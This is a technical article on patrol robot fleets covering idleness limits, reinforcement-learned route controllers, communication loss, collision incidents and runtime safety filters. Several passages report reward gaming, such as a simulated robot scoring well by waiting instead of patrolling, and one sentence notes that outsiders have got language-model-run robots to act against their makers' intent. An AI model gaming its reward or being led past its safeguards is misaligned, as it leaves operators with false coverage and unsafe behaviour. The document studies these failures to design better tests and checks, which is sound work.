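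With only 25 windows, the difference at 180 seconds is just three successful attacks. At 30 seconds, entering behind a departing robot worked every time, so it beat the learning intruder. Ward and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few recordings. No person or machine tried to get past the rovers, and the rovers did not run the other three strategies.

Some of the study's assumptions favour the intruder. The intruder sees the position of every robot and the idleness of every point at all times, which on a real site would require a hacked control console or many hidden cameras. It can also appear at any point without being noticed on the way. Ward and colleagues justify this with the example of a trusted insider, whose presence raises no suspicion until the attack begins.

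Other assumptions favour the patrol. A robot's visit always stops the attack, as if sensors never missed anyone. The intruder values every point equally, whereas a thief would concentrate on the few that matter to him. There are no fixed cameras or guards, and the robots never respond to suspicious behaviour. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing patrol strategies, but they do not predict how often burglars would succeed at a particular site.

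### What any route controller should have to show

To meet the first requirement, coverage, an operator should state the duration of the shortest intrusion that the fleet must catch, and the controller should keep the idleness of every point, not just the average, at or below that duration. This limit must hold from the first minutes of a patrol and for the slowest travel times in the stated operating conditions.

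The fleet should also stay within the limit when a robot breaks down, so it needs spare robots. On the ring, a fleet of four that loses one can re-space to a wait of 240 seconds, below the 300 that the intruder needs, but until it does, one gap lasts 360 seconds. With five robots, the gap after a failure is 288 seconds, which is too short for the intruder even before the others adjust. A single spare does not solve the problem of losing several robots at once.

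In addition to the idleness target, operators need a limit on how old information can be when it reaches the supervisor. A robot can meet its idleness target and still report a cut fence ten minutes after finding it, which gives the intruder ten more minutes before the supervisor knows.

If a fleet is too small to meet the coverage limit, its visits must be hard to predict. Engineers can test this by running recorded patrols against an intruder model that learns from them, as the Bristol team did, and against simpler models, such as an intruder who enters behind a departing robot. They should report the intruder's success at the weakest point for each fleet size, including the size left after a robot fails. They should also assume that the attacker knows the patrol method, since he may have watched for months.

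The supervisor, unlike an intruder, should be able to predict the fleet well enough to notice when it misbehaves. The console can show where each robot is heading and why, as long as outsiders cannot read the messages that carry this information. The route planner should also randomize destinations and departure times, but a robot passing a pedestrian should move steadily and predictably.

These requirements apply equally to a written rule and a learned controller. An engineer can calculate the worst idleness of a fixed tour on paper and then check that the robots keep to their schedule, but a learned controller can still neglect a gate after a thousand good simulated patrols. A simple safeguard is to give each point its own timer, which overrides the controller and sends a robot before the limit expires. The timer must trigger early enough for the robot to arrive in time, and it works only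 while the fleet has enough robots to reach all the points that fall due together.

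## How learned patrol controllers are trained and how they fail

Researchers have trained several controllers to choose patrol routes, but there is no evidence that any fleet in service uses one. Most were trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several controllers learn together by trial and error to earn a high reward for their joint behaviour. Engineers specify only the reward, so an oversight in it can lead the controllers to learn routes that leave gaps in the patrol.

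### A training run, step by step

Learned patrol controllers train in simulation because they need far more practice than real robots could provide. In *Cooperative Patrol Routing*, Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte (2025) trained each controller for 100 million steps, which took one to eight hours on a single computer. Each step represented about ten minutes of patrol, so the same training on real streets would take roughly 1,900 years.

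A controller called MAGEC shows how the training works. Goeckner, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Distributed Coordination*, had four simulated robots patrol a map in episodes of 200 steps. Training repeats this cycle:

1. **Observation.** Each robot receives the part of the patrol graph within a set radius, including the idleness of the points, the lengths of the routes and the positions of any teammates.
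2. **Action.** A robot at a point picks one of the routes that leave it. A robot already on a route must continue to the end.
3. **Reward.** On reaching a point, the robot earns that point's idleness divided by the average idleness of all points. At the end of the episode every robot also earns a bonus, which is larger when the average idleness is lower.
4. **Update.** A second neural network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. When a choice earns more than the critic predicted, training makes the controller more likely to repeat it. When it earns less, training makes it less likely.

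Suppose the average idleness is 120 seconds. A robot that reaches a post left unvisited for 240 seconds earns a reward of 2, while one that follows a teammate to a post visited 30 seconds ago earns 0.25. Over many episodes, the robots learn to spread out without being programmed to.

To judge the robots' choices well during training, the critic needs more information than they have. When a team does well, any one robot's choice may have contributed little, and a robot that sees only its surroundings cannot tell. MAGEC's critic therefore receives the idleness of every point on the map, which a simulator can easily supply. Goeckner and colleagues discard the critic after training, so on patrol each robot has no extra information and acts on what it observes and the messages it receives. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

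All the robots run copies of the same controller, so the team can grow or shrink without retraining. But if two robots stand at the same point with the same information, identical controllers may send both down the same route. Wang and colleagues, whose work on worst idleness appeared in the previous section, solve this by numbering the robots that are ready to leave a point at the same time and giving each robot its number as an extra input.

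### Rewards that produce the wrong patrol

Palma-Borda and colleagues planned routes for human police patrols in Málaga, but their problems with the reward would apply equally to robots. They divided three districts into cells 50 metres across and used 304,125 crime reports to score the cells. Their first reward was the total score of the cells where patrols stood, and all the simulated patrols went to one high-crime cell and stayed there. When the researchers divided each cell's score by its number of visits, the patrols all moved to one high-crime neighbourhood and stayed there.

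The reward that worked also penalizes patrols for leaving the district and, less heavily, for entering cells of little interest, and it gives a bonus to the first patrol to reach a cell. Each patrol receives the whole team's reward plus its own share a second time, to discourage it from idling while its teammates earn the reward. This reward still steers patrols away from quiet places. That is reasonable for police who cannot cover a whole district in one shift, but an intruder at a fenced depot would head for those places.

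A less obvious weakness of rewards based on idleness is that frequent visits and a single late visit can earn the same total. Ward, McConville and Hunt (2024), in *Lightweight Decentralized Neural Network-Based Strategies for Multi-Robot Patrolling*, rewarded a robot in proportion to a point's idleness on arrival, as several earlier researchers had done. Suppose that over an hour robots reach one gate every five minutes and another only once, at the end. If the reward equals the idleness in minutes, the first gate yields twelve rewards of 5 and the second yields one reward of 60, so the totals are equal. Training usually counts later rewards for less, which favours early visits but still does not directly minimize the longest gap between visits.

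Wang and colleagues replaced this kind of reward with a cost equal to the longest weighted idleness so far, excluding a starting period. If the robots on the ring of twelve posts normally return every 240 seconds but once leave a post for 480, the cost rises to 480 and never comes down. The long-run average cost therefore approaches the worst idleness, and good performance elsewhere cannot make up for one neglected post. They proved that a controller that minimizes the average cost also minimizes the worst idleness. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a controller, and in practice training uses finite runs and discounts later costs.

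Those finite runs let a robot score well without patrolling. Suppose two posts are 20 seconds apart, and at each decision a robot can either travel to the other post or wait a tenth of a second. Shuttling between the posts gives a worst idleness of 40 seconds. If a practice run ends after 300 decisions, a robot that only waits finishes in 30 seconds with an average cost of about 15, so training would favour never visiting the other post. Wang and colleagues fixed this by ending each run after a fixed amount of simulated time and weighting each cost by how long it lasted. In a ten-minute run, the waiting robot's average cost is about 300.

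A badly chosen measure can also hide neglect after training. Earlier tests of CBLS, a Bayesian rule that keeps learning on patrol, averaged the idleness recorded at each visit. If robots reach one gate every minute and another once an hour, that average is about two minutes, because 60 of the 61 visits are to the busy gate. The average over both gates and the whole hour is about 15 minutes. Ward and colleagues used this second average and found that the mean idleness of CBLS was about four times that of the best method.

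### Graph networks and imitation

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so one built for twelve patrol points cannot accept a thirteenth. A graph neural network avoids this by applying the same small calculation at every point. Each point starts with a few numbers, such as its idleness. In each round, the network combines a point's numbers with those of its neighbours and the lengths of the connecting routes. MAGEC uses ten rounds, so a point's result can reflect conditions up to ten routes away. The controller then scores the neighbouring points and chooses among them.

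Ward and colleagues used one round. Their network, SUNS, gives point i a score of

u(i) = f₁(idleness of i, distance to i) + Σ f₂(idleness of j, distance to j, length of route i–j),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of point i, and f₁ and f₂ are small trained networks. Together they contain fewer than 50 trained numbers. Graph networks and reinforcement learning are not rivals here, since trial and error trained both SUNS and MAGEC.

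Patrol controllers can also learn by imitation instead of trial and error. Engineers run an existing patrol method, record the move it makes in each situation, and train a network to make the same moves. The network starts with sensible behaviour, but it also copies the original method's weaknesses. A small mistake can lead it into situations missing from the recordings, where it has no example to follow. Wang and colleagues first train both the controller and the critic on recordings of hand-written methods, then continue with reinforcement learning. This combination performed best among the learning methods they tried.

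Ward and colleagues also found that SUNS was more complicated than necessary. Removing the neighbours' information made little difference, so they fitted a much smaller function, MNS, with three artificial neurons. Its only inputs are a point's idleness and its distance. An engineer could plot the score for every realistic pair of values and check, for example, that a longer wait never lowers a gate's score. This check would be impossible for most learned controllers, but it would not establish how twelve robots using MNS behave together.

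### Learned controllers against hand-written rules

Ward and colleagues trained SUNS with a single robot on ten artificial maps, repeated the training from 30 random starting points, and kept the network that did best on ten other maps. For teams, they added a hand-written rule that a robot ignores any neighbouring point a teammate has announced as its destination, unless teammates have claimed all of them. In early trials this rule generally did better than simple learned methods of coordination. In both SUNS and MNS, the learned part scores the points and a hand-written rule keeps the robots apart.

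The researchers compared both controllers with an auction rule (DTAP) and two Bayesian rules (SEBS and CBLS) on four maps not used to train SUNS. They tested each method in 120 simulated six-hour patrols, with teams of 1 to 12 robots. For each combination of map and team size, they divided each method's idleness by the lowest idleness any method achieved, so the best possible score is 1.

| Average over all maps and team sizes | Auction rule (DTAP) | Bayesian rule (SEBS) | Bayesian rule (CBLS) | Learned (SUNS) | Learned (MNS) |
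|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean idleness, relative to best | 1.26 | 1.19 | 4.10 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Longest gap at each point, relative to best | 1.55 | 1.53 | 6.60 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| Share of simulated attacks stopped | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The learned controllers had significantly lower mean idleness than all three rules and stopped more attacks. Their longest gaps between visits were shorter than those of both Bayesian rules, but their advantage over the auction rule was not statistically significant. This measure understates the true worst case because it takes the longest gap at each point and then averages over the points.

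The averages also hide large differences between sites, and the better controller for a site can depend on the number of robots. On the map of an office floor, four robots using the auction rule had an average longest gap of 340 seconds, compared with 442 for MNS. With twelve robots, the auction rule's gap grew to 660 seconds, while that of MNS fell to 190.

Goeckner and colleagues trained MAGEC on one map with four robots and tested it on another with six. With unlimited observation and no lost messages, MAGEC had much lower average idleness than the two Bayesian rules and AHPA, a hand-written method with a largely fixed visiting order. When conditions were more restricted but no robot failed, AHPA sometimes did better. This agrees with the theory in the previous section, since a well-planned fixed order is hard to improve on when nothing changes. The evidence is limited because each experiment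 consisted of three 30-minute simulated runs.

The Málaga test compared the learned controller with a greedy rule that sends each patrol to the neighbouring cell with the highest score. The results below are for ten patrols that started in high-crime cells, with the learned controller using its widest field of view.

| District | Top 3% of cells visited: greedy | Top 3%: learned | Top 20% of cells visited: greedy | Top 20%: learned |
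|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 3 (1.8 km²) | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Zone 9 (1.8 km²) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Zone 10 (3.0 km²) | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The learned controller performed best by a wide margin in the two smaller districts. In the largest, it missed nearly half of the most important cells. The best learned result from that starting point came from a controller with a narrower view, and it was still only 0.59. Palma-Borda and colleagues attribute this to the district's size and scattered crime, which make training harder. They had already changed the penalties and bonuses there to get the controller to train at all.

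They also conclude that ten patrols are no better than five. In the largest district, however, the learned controller seems not to have learned to use the extra five. Going from five patrols to ten there raised the greedy rule's coverage of the top 3 per cent of cells from 0.55 to 0.81, while the learned controller's coverage fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

Wang and colleagues report that their method achieved lower worst-case weighted idleness than representative existing methods on artificial and real maps. The method assumes that each robot has the positions of the whole team and the idleness of every point. A reliable network could provide this information, but the method's advantage may not hold at a site with poor radio coverage.

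None of these four studies ran its learned controller on real robots. Three compared it mainly with rules that choose one move at a time, so their results do not show that learning beats a carefully computed tour or partition on an unchanging site.

### New maps, slow routes and larger teams

SUNS and MAGEC both worked on maps they had not trained on, partly because they apply the same calculation to every point. Both research groups note that a graph-based controller from 2023, built to make patrols unpredictable, appears to need retraining for each new site. Palma-Borda and colleagues trained separately for each district, so their results don't show how a controller trained in one district would perform in another.

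Controllers can also perform worse on a familiar map when travel times change. In their later study of changing conditions, Ward and colleagues made the speed on every route fluctuate rapidly and at random, while the robots kept using their original travel times. The mean idleness of MNS rose to 3.7 times its normal level with one robot and 6.7 times with sixteen. With sixteen robots, idleness rose slightly more under two hand-written rules, to 7.2 and 7.7 times normal. Slower routes would cause part of the increase under any controller. Ward and colleagues attribute the larger increase in bigger teams to poorer coordination, since coordination depends on accurate travel times and matters more when the fleet is crowded.

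Adding robots can lengthen the longest gaps between visits. On a grid-shaped map in the 2024 study, going from eight to twelve robots cut the mean idleness of MNS from 15 to 12 seconds but raised its average longest gap from 77 to 119 seconds. One Bayesian rule showed the same pattern, so learning is not the cause. Robots in a larger team are more likely to obstruct one another.

### Lost messages

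Ward and colleagues tested their controllers in a simulator where each robot rejected incoming messages with a fixed probability. The table gives the mean idleness of MNS relative to the same team with perfect communication.

| Messages lost | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1.23 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 2.46 |
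| 100% | 1.29 | 1.70 | 2.23 | 2.65 |

The decline was gradual and similar to that of the Bayesian rule SEBS. Larger teams lost more because they had benefited more from coordination. Even without communication, twelve robots had lower mean idleness than a single robot. The study did not report how message loss affected the longest gaps.

MAGEC seems more robust, losing little performance when only 10 per cent of messages arrived. This is partly because its robots can send their positions up to once a second, so even with nine in ten messages lost, an update gets through about every ten seconds. Ward's robots send one message on reaching each point, and if it is lost, a teammate's record of that point may stay outdated until a robot visits it again.

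Goeckner and colleagues also assume that a robot can tell, without receiving a message, when any point within its observation radius was last visited. That radius was 40 metres in most of their tests. A real depot would need a way to provide this information, such as an electronic tag at each gate that stores the time of the last visit. Even with this assumption, MAGEC performed poorly without any messages.

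Both studies drop each message independently. Real radios often lose many messages in a row, as when a robot goes behind a steel warehouse and receives nothing for several minutes. A fleet that tolerates losing every other message may still fail when one robot receives none for ten minutes.

### Teammates that stop or send false reports

Goeckner and colleagues removed two of MAGEC's six robots at fixed times during a patrol. The controller had never been trained on robot failures, but the remaining robots adapted because it chooses each move from the current situation rather than from a plan for six robots. When only 10 per cent of messages arrived, MAGEC had the lowest average idleness of the methods tested, though SEBS came close in some cases. AHPA did very badly when the message announcing a failure was lost, because the remaining robots kept to a division of work that included the missing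 robot.

Deleting a robot from a simulation is a milder test than a real breakdown, in which the robot may block an aisle or continue to transmit. Under the coordination rule for SUNS and MNS, a robot claims its next point by announcing it before setting off, and teammates ignore that point when choosing among their neighbours. The published procedure puts no time limit on the claim. If the robot gets stuck on the way, its teammates may continue to avoid a point that no robot will check. Making claims expire shortly after the expected arrival time would prevent this.

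A robot that has lost track of its position could do more damage. If it reports reaching the north gate while standing at the south gate, every teammate resets the north gate's idleness to zero. The fleet then neglects the north gate because its records show recent visits. Neither study tested such false reports.

Research on cooperative games suggests that one compromised member can make a trained team fail. In 2020, Jieyu Lin and colleagues interfered with what a single member of a trained team observed in the combat game StarCraft II, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9 per cent to zero. The size of this effect may not carry over to patrol robots, because the task is different and the interference was deliberate. Even so, a controller that passes a test in which a robot is removed can fail one in which a robot is corrupted.

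### From simulation to a real site

The simulators differ in how much of the physical world they include. Ward and colleagues ran the tests with lost messages in a fast simulator that moves robots along lines on a map, without laser scanners, position errors or collisions. Their main comparison used a slower simulator that includes all three but is not fully three-dimensional. MAGEC was trained without obstacles and tested in a simulator that added walls and sensor noise. These simulators are useful intermediate steps, and the hand-written rules in Ward's comparison have already moved from the slower simulator to real robots.

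A learned controller that chooses only the next destination is less affected by errors in simulated friction or balance than one that controls a robot's gait, because separate navigation software steers the robot and avoids obstacles. The main risk is that real robots take longer than expected. They slow down for pedestrians, wait at doors and leave the patrol to recharge, and each delay changes the situations in which the controller has to choose.

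Field experience gives reason for caution about larger teams. According to Goeckner and colleagues, the US defence research agency DARPA used nearly 200 ground and air vehicles in urban combat exercises under its OFFSET programme. The vehicles had serious problems coordinating when they dropped out often and communication was difficult. The simulations introduce the same two disturbances one robot or one message at a time.

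### Language models as controllers

A language model could let a supervisor type "check the north fence more often after dark" instead of editing a schedule. The model would turn the sentence into destinations and times, and ordinary navigation software would guide the robot to them. A vision-language model also accepts camera images, so it could send a second robot to look at a gate that appears damaged. Some newer models output the robot's movements directly.

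Demonstrations on real robot teams have involved tasks other than patrol. In February 2025, the Californian robot maker Figure presented a video of two humanoids putting away groceries together, both controlled by the same vision-language-action model. A company's demonstration with two robots in a kitchen gives little indication of how twelve would cover a depot overnight. None of the patrol studies above uses a language model.

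Language models would bring some failures that SUNS and MAGEC cannot have. A language model can name a gate that does not exist or leave a real one out of a plausible list. SUNS and MAGEC avoid these errors because they choose only from the available routes on a patrol graph. Rewording a request to a language model may also change the patrol, and engineers cannot test every wording. Researchers have also shown that outsiders can get some robots run by language models to take actions that the robots' makers meant them to refuse.

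A more cautious design would let the model suggest changes but not command robots. Conventional software would reject unknown destinations, calculate the longest gap between visits under the new plan, and show the supervisor any point where the gap would exceed its limit. The supervisor could then direct the fleet more easily without relying on the model to maintain coverage.

### Tests for a learned route-chooser

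Developers should freeze the controller before testing it, and test it on maps that were not used to train it or to choose between trained versions. The maps should include awkward shapes found on real sites, such as long fences, dead ends and a remote post. Developers should report a separate result for each fleet size in the stated operating conditions, since the Málaga controller got worse with more patrols. They should also run a computed tour, a partition and a simple greedy rule on the same maps. If one of these does as well, the operator gains nothing from the learned controller, which is harder to check.

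Tests of robot failure should include cases where a robot stops in a narrow aisle, stops after claiming a gate, or keeps transmitting from the wrong position, as well as cases where it is simply removed. Each failure should occur at the worst moment of the patrol, such as just before the robot reaches the point that has gone longest without a visit. Testers should measure the longest time any point goes unvisited while the remaining robots adjust, and how well those robots perform afterwards.

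Communication tests should include long interruptions, delayed messages and a total loss of contact, in addition to random losses. Total loss needs testing because both MNS and MAGEC performed much worse without any messages. If the fleet cannot meet its coverage limit without contact, the robots need a simple fallback, such as each patrolling a fixed section of the site until contact returns.

The pass mark should be a stated worst-case limit, for example that no gate goes unvisited for more than 300 seconds with six robots, or more than 400 seconds in the ten minutes after a robot fails. Testers should apply it to the worst gate in the worst run. They can search many thousands of simulated patrols for a gate that exceeds the limit, but the final trials should use real robots on the site, with the doors, traffic and radio conditions they will face in service.

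## Keeping robots from hitting people and each other

On 7 July 2016, a Knightscope K5 patrolling Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, collided with a 16-month-old boy. The robot was five feet tall and weighed 300 pounds (136 kilograms). The boy had a scraped leg and a swollen foot, and the shopping centre took its two K5s off patrol.

The boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit his head, he fell face down, and "the robot did not stop and it kept moving forward" (Crowe, 2016, *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, she said she saw her son bump into the robot, which then ran over his right foot, and she tried to push it back.

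Knightscope (2016) published a different account on 13 July. It said that the robot veered left to avoid the boy, that he ran backwards into its front quarter, and that the robot then stopped and he fell. According to KTVU's summary of the company's video, the robot stopped before the boy ran into it. The order matters because a stationary robot cannot roll over a child's foot, though he can still be hurt by running into it.

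The robot's records could have settled the matter. A time-stamped log of wheel speed and steering would show whether the robot was moving at contact and whether it rolled forward afterwards. Its laser readings would show how far away the boy was when the robot first reacted. Knightscope's statement only summarizes such evidence, reporting no vibration alert and no motor fault. A company spokesman argued that the motors would have faulted if the robot had run over something. This is true only if a toddler's foot puts enough load on the motors of a 300-pound machine to cause a fault, which engineers could have tested with a dummy foot.

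On 22 September 2023, fixed cameras recorded a Starship food-delivery robot knocking down a parking attendant at Arizona State University. According to the police report by Van Buhler (2023), the footage shows the robot passing her, abruptly reversing into her, and continuing backwards as she fell. It then moved forward a few feet and reversed towards her again. The officer saw nothing in front of the robot to explain why it reversed into her, so the footage did not establish the cause. By July 2026 she had sued Starship, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

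Waymo released a more useful statement than Knightscope's after one of its robotaxis struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. It said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, according to Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026). This implies that braking removed at least 87 per cent of the car's kinetic energy. The speeds are the company's own figures, but investigators can compare them with the car's data. Knightscope gave only a typical speed of about one mile per hour, not the speed at contact.

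### Later injuries

No injury by a patrol robot seems to have been as well documented since the K5 case. This is weak evidence of safety, because that case became public only after the mother spoke to a television station. She also said a guard had told her that another child was hurt the same week, but nobody has confirmed this. Knightscope said its robots had driven more than 25,000 miles without an earlier reported incident. One injury in that distance is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in about 4,500 miles to one in about a million. Kim, Jeon and colleagues noted in *Risk Assessment of Urban Patrol Robots Using CPTED* (2023) that there was little research on the hazards patrol robots create while driving.

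On 28 September 2026, a police patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, drove into a folding table and broke about 20 plant pots (김, 2026, *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'*). The accident damaged only property. The robot had not recognised the lower part of the table as an obstacle.

Delivery robots are the nearest comparison, since they are often similar in size and share the same pavements. In autumn 2026, one crossed a road in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light, and a bus braked suddenly and hit it. Nine bus passengers were hurt, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. Starship, which developed the robot, said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused it, and that its light sensor was not working properly. A robot can therefore keep its distance from every pedestrian and still cause injuries by entering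 the path of a vehicle.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

A robot moving at speed v travels some distance before its brakes begin to act, then more while it slows down. If the reaction time is t and the braking rate is a, the total stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a).

A robot moving at 1.3 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking rate of 1.5 metres per second squared, travels 0.39 metres before it starts braking and another 0.56 metres before it stops. It therefore needs 0.95 metres and about 1.17 seconds to stop. A child running towards it at 2 metres per second covers another 2.3 metres in that time, so the robot must detect the child about 3.3 metres away.

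The table applies the same reaction time and braking rate to other speeds. The Jeonju robot patrols a riverside path at night, according to Seoul Shinmun's *전북자치경찰 자율순찰 로봇, 안전 지킴이로 떴다* (2026). The last row uses the top speed at which South Korea treats certified outdoor robots as pedestrians, according to *Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robot*, an entry in a Korean smart-city catalogue.

| Robot | Speed | Stopping distance | Detection distance for a running child |
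|---|---|---|---|
| K5 at its typical speed in 2016 | 0.45 m/s | 0.2 m | 1.4 m |
| Patrol robot in Jeonju | 1.1 m/s | 0.7 m | 2.8 m |
| Robot in the example | 1.3 m/s | 0.95 m | 3.3 m |
| South Korean speed limit | 4.2 m/s | 7.0 m | 13 m |

These distances only ensure that the robot has stopped by the time the child reaches it. The child can still run into it, so a patrol robot also needs soft edges and a shape that doesn't trap feet.

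Reaction time includes taking the sensor reading, recognising the child, choosing a response and applying the brakes. Doubling it to 0.6 seconds adds about a metre to the detection distance in the example, because both the robot and the child keep moving. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the detection distance rises from 3.3 to about 5.6 metres.

Long-range sensors alone do not solve this problem. Knightscope said in 2016 that the K5 could sense its surroundings from less than an inch to more than 300 feet away, far beyond the 1.4 metres in the table. But the software must also recognise a small child quickly and allow for sudden changes of direction. If a pillar hides a child until he is two metres away, the example robot cannot stop before he reaches it. To stop in time, it would have to slow to about 0.7 metres per second as it passed the pillar.

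### Penalties, constrained training and checks at run time

The learned patrol controllers in the previous section mostly chose destinations and left obstacle avoidance to other software. When a learned controller also sets speed and steering, developers can put a safety limit in the reward, in a separate constraint on training, or in software that checks commands while the robot is running.

The simplest safeguard to add is a collision penalty in the training reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions. Suppose a shortcut past a busy entrance earns a robot an extra reward of 1 and carries a one in a thousand chance of hitting someone. With a collision penalty of 100, the expected loss is 0.1, so training favours the shortcut. A penalty of 10,000 raises the expected loss to 10 and removes the incentive, but collisions may be too rare in training for the controller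 to learn from them. A very large penalty can also teach the robot to stay at its charger instead of patrolling.

Constrained training keeps harm separate from reward. Developers define a cost, such as 1 for every collision, and look for the controller that

earns the highest expected reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ C.

A common method trains the controller on reward minus m times cost. The training program raises the multiplier m when the average cost exceeds the limit C and lowers it when the average falls below C. Developers don't have to guess the right penalty, but the limit usually applies only to the average. If C is 0.01 collisions per patrol, a controller that hits somebody in 10 of 1,000 patrols meets the limit.

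The average also comes from simulated patrols, so it may not hold at a site with different crowds. Training can miss the limit even in simulation. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) reports that training is often unstable in practice because the multiplier is inaccurate while the controller is still learning.

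Automatic checks can overrule a robot's controller during a patrol, however the controller was trained. Engineers can then focus their safety proof on the check, which is usually much simpler than the controller. The check still depends on accurate sensors, working brakes and a realistic model of how the robot moves.

### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers developed the Simplex arrangement in the 1990s so that they could use complicated control software without trusting it. It has three parts. An advanced controller, which may be learned, does the normal work. A simple backup controller has one task that engineers can verify, such as braking in a straight line. Before each command, a monitor decides which controller runs the robot.

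The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe if the learned controller ran for one more step. Suppose the example robot, which needs 0.95 metres to stop, is moving at 1.3 metres per second towards a crate 1.2 metres ahead. The monitor runs ten times a second, so the robot travels 0.13 metres between checks. One more step would leave 1.07 metres, which is enough to stop, so the monitor lets the learned controller continue. At the next check, another step would leave only 0.94 metres, too little for the backup to stop the robot in time, so the monitor switches to braking immediately.

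Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, replace this all-or-nothing switch with a blend of the two commands. Their software does the following at each step:

1. It takes the command that normal navigation wants and the braking command that suits the particular robot. A car-like robot, for example, cannot turn on the spot while it brakes.
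2. It tries the whole navigation command and simulates the next step.
3. From there, it simulates every nearby robot braking to a halt and checks that each pair stays far enough apart all the way.
4. If the check fails, it tries a smaller share of the navigation command and a larger share of braking, ending with full braking.

If navigation commands an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared and the backup brakes at 1.5, an equal mixture brakes at 0.5. All robots in a group of neighbours use the same mixing ratio, so that every check applies to the commands they actually carry out. However, one close encounter can slow robots elsewhere in the group.

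Kim and colleagues prove that if the robots can brake safely at the start, they will remain able to do so. The proof assumes that each robot brakes as the model predicts. It also assumes that a stopped robot is safe, so it suits wheeled warehouse robots better than drones or boats.

### Shields

A shield applies to choices made from a list, such as which aisle to enter next. Before the patrol, engineers model the site as a finite set of situations and mark the dangerous ones, such as two robots facing each other in a one-lane aisle. A program works backwards from these to find every choice that could make danger unavoidable. During the patrol, the shield removes those choices, and the learned controller picks from the rest.

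The analysis is exact if the list of situations is complete, but the list grows quickly with the number of robots. Three robots on the ring of twelve posts can occupy 12³ = 1,728 combinations of positions. Twelve robots can occupy nearly nine trillion, not counting their speeds or directions. Choi and colleagues name this growth as the main difficulty in designing shields for teams. Giving each aisle its own small shield that admits one robot at a time can limit this growth, although a queue outside the aisle can create another hazard.

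### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives the robot a continuous measure of how much safety margin remains. For robots i and j, with centres at positions pᵢ and pⱼ and a minimum allowed separation R, a common choice is

hᵢⱼ = |pᵢ − pⱼ|² − R².

The value is positive while the robots are far enough apart and zero at the limit. A safety filter, software that checks each command and changes it as little as needed, then requires

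rate of change of hᵢⱼ ≥ −α·hᵢⱼ,

where α is a positive number that sets how cautious the filter is. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds and the robots start far enough apart, the margin never becomes negative.

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other at 1.3 metres per second each, with R = 1 metre and α = 1 per second. At 3 metres apart, the margin is 3² − 1² = 8, and it shrinks at 6 times the closing speed. The closing speed can therefore be at most 8/6 = 1.33 metres per second, or 0.67 for each robot. The limit for each robot falls to 0.38 metres per second at 2 metres apart and to zero at 1 metre.

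To find the command for each robot, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second. If u* is the velocity that the learned controller wants, the filter chooses the velocity u that

minimises |u − u*|²,

subject to 2(pᵢ − pⱼ)·u ≥ −½·α·hᵢⱼ for every neighbour j, with u within the robot's physical limits.

The dot product measures movement directly towards or away from the neighbour, so the robot is still free to move sideways. The factor of one half splits responsibility equally between the two robots. If both obey, their combined movement satisfies the condition for the pair.

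Real robots cannot change speed instantly, so Kim and colleagues apply the rule twice to obtain a condition on acceleration. They define ψ = ḣ + λ₁h, where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and require the rate of change of ψ to be at least −λ₂ψ. Written out, this is

ḧ + (λ₁ + λ₂)·ḣ + λ₁λ₂·h ≥ 0,

where ḧ is the rate at which ḣ itself changes and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive numbers chosen by engineers. The filter then begins to brake before a high approach speed becomes dangerous.

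Engineers can write such functions by hand for simple vehicles. For more complicated ones, researchers train neural networks to estimate which situations are safe. Choi and colleagues point out that learned functions lack the firm guarantees of calculated ones. A learned filter therefore needs its own tests and cannot automatically be trusted to check another learned controller.

### Results with several robots

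Kim and colleagues tested their method in simulations with up to 30 robots and on five real robots that moved in five different ways. On the real robots, the blended commands kept every pair far enough apart. When the researchers ran the navigation commands without the braking check, the robots broke the separation limit, even though those commands came from a barrier-function controller. This shows that a correct safety condition does not keep robots apart if they cannot always satisfy it.

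Choi and colleagues trained a controller to steer drones away from places where three or more would meet. If several come close anyway, the software identifies the neighbour that needs the most urgent response, and a filter corrects the drone's movement. In tests on small Crazyflie drones and in simulated air-taxi traffic, this reduced conflicts without making journeys much longer. Responding to the most urgent neighbour is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee safety from the others at that moment.

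Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, train controllers to reproduce a safety filter's corrections, then run them without the filter. They do this partly to reduce computation, since a central filter needs one condition for every pair of robots, which means 3 conditions for three robots, 66 for twelve and 190 for twenty. The controllers had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. A controller trained with three robots also worked in teams of up to twenty, but stayed free of collisions only in teams of up to eight.

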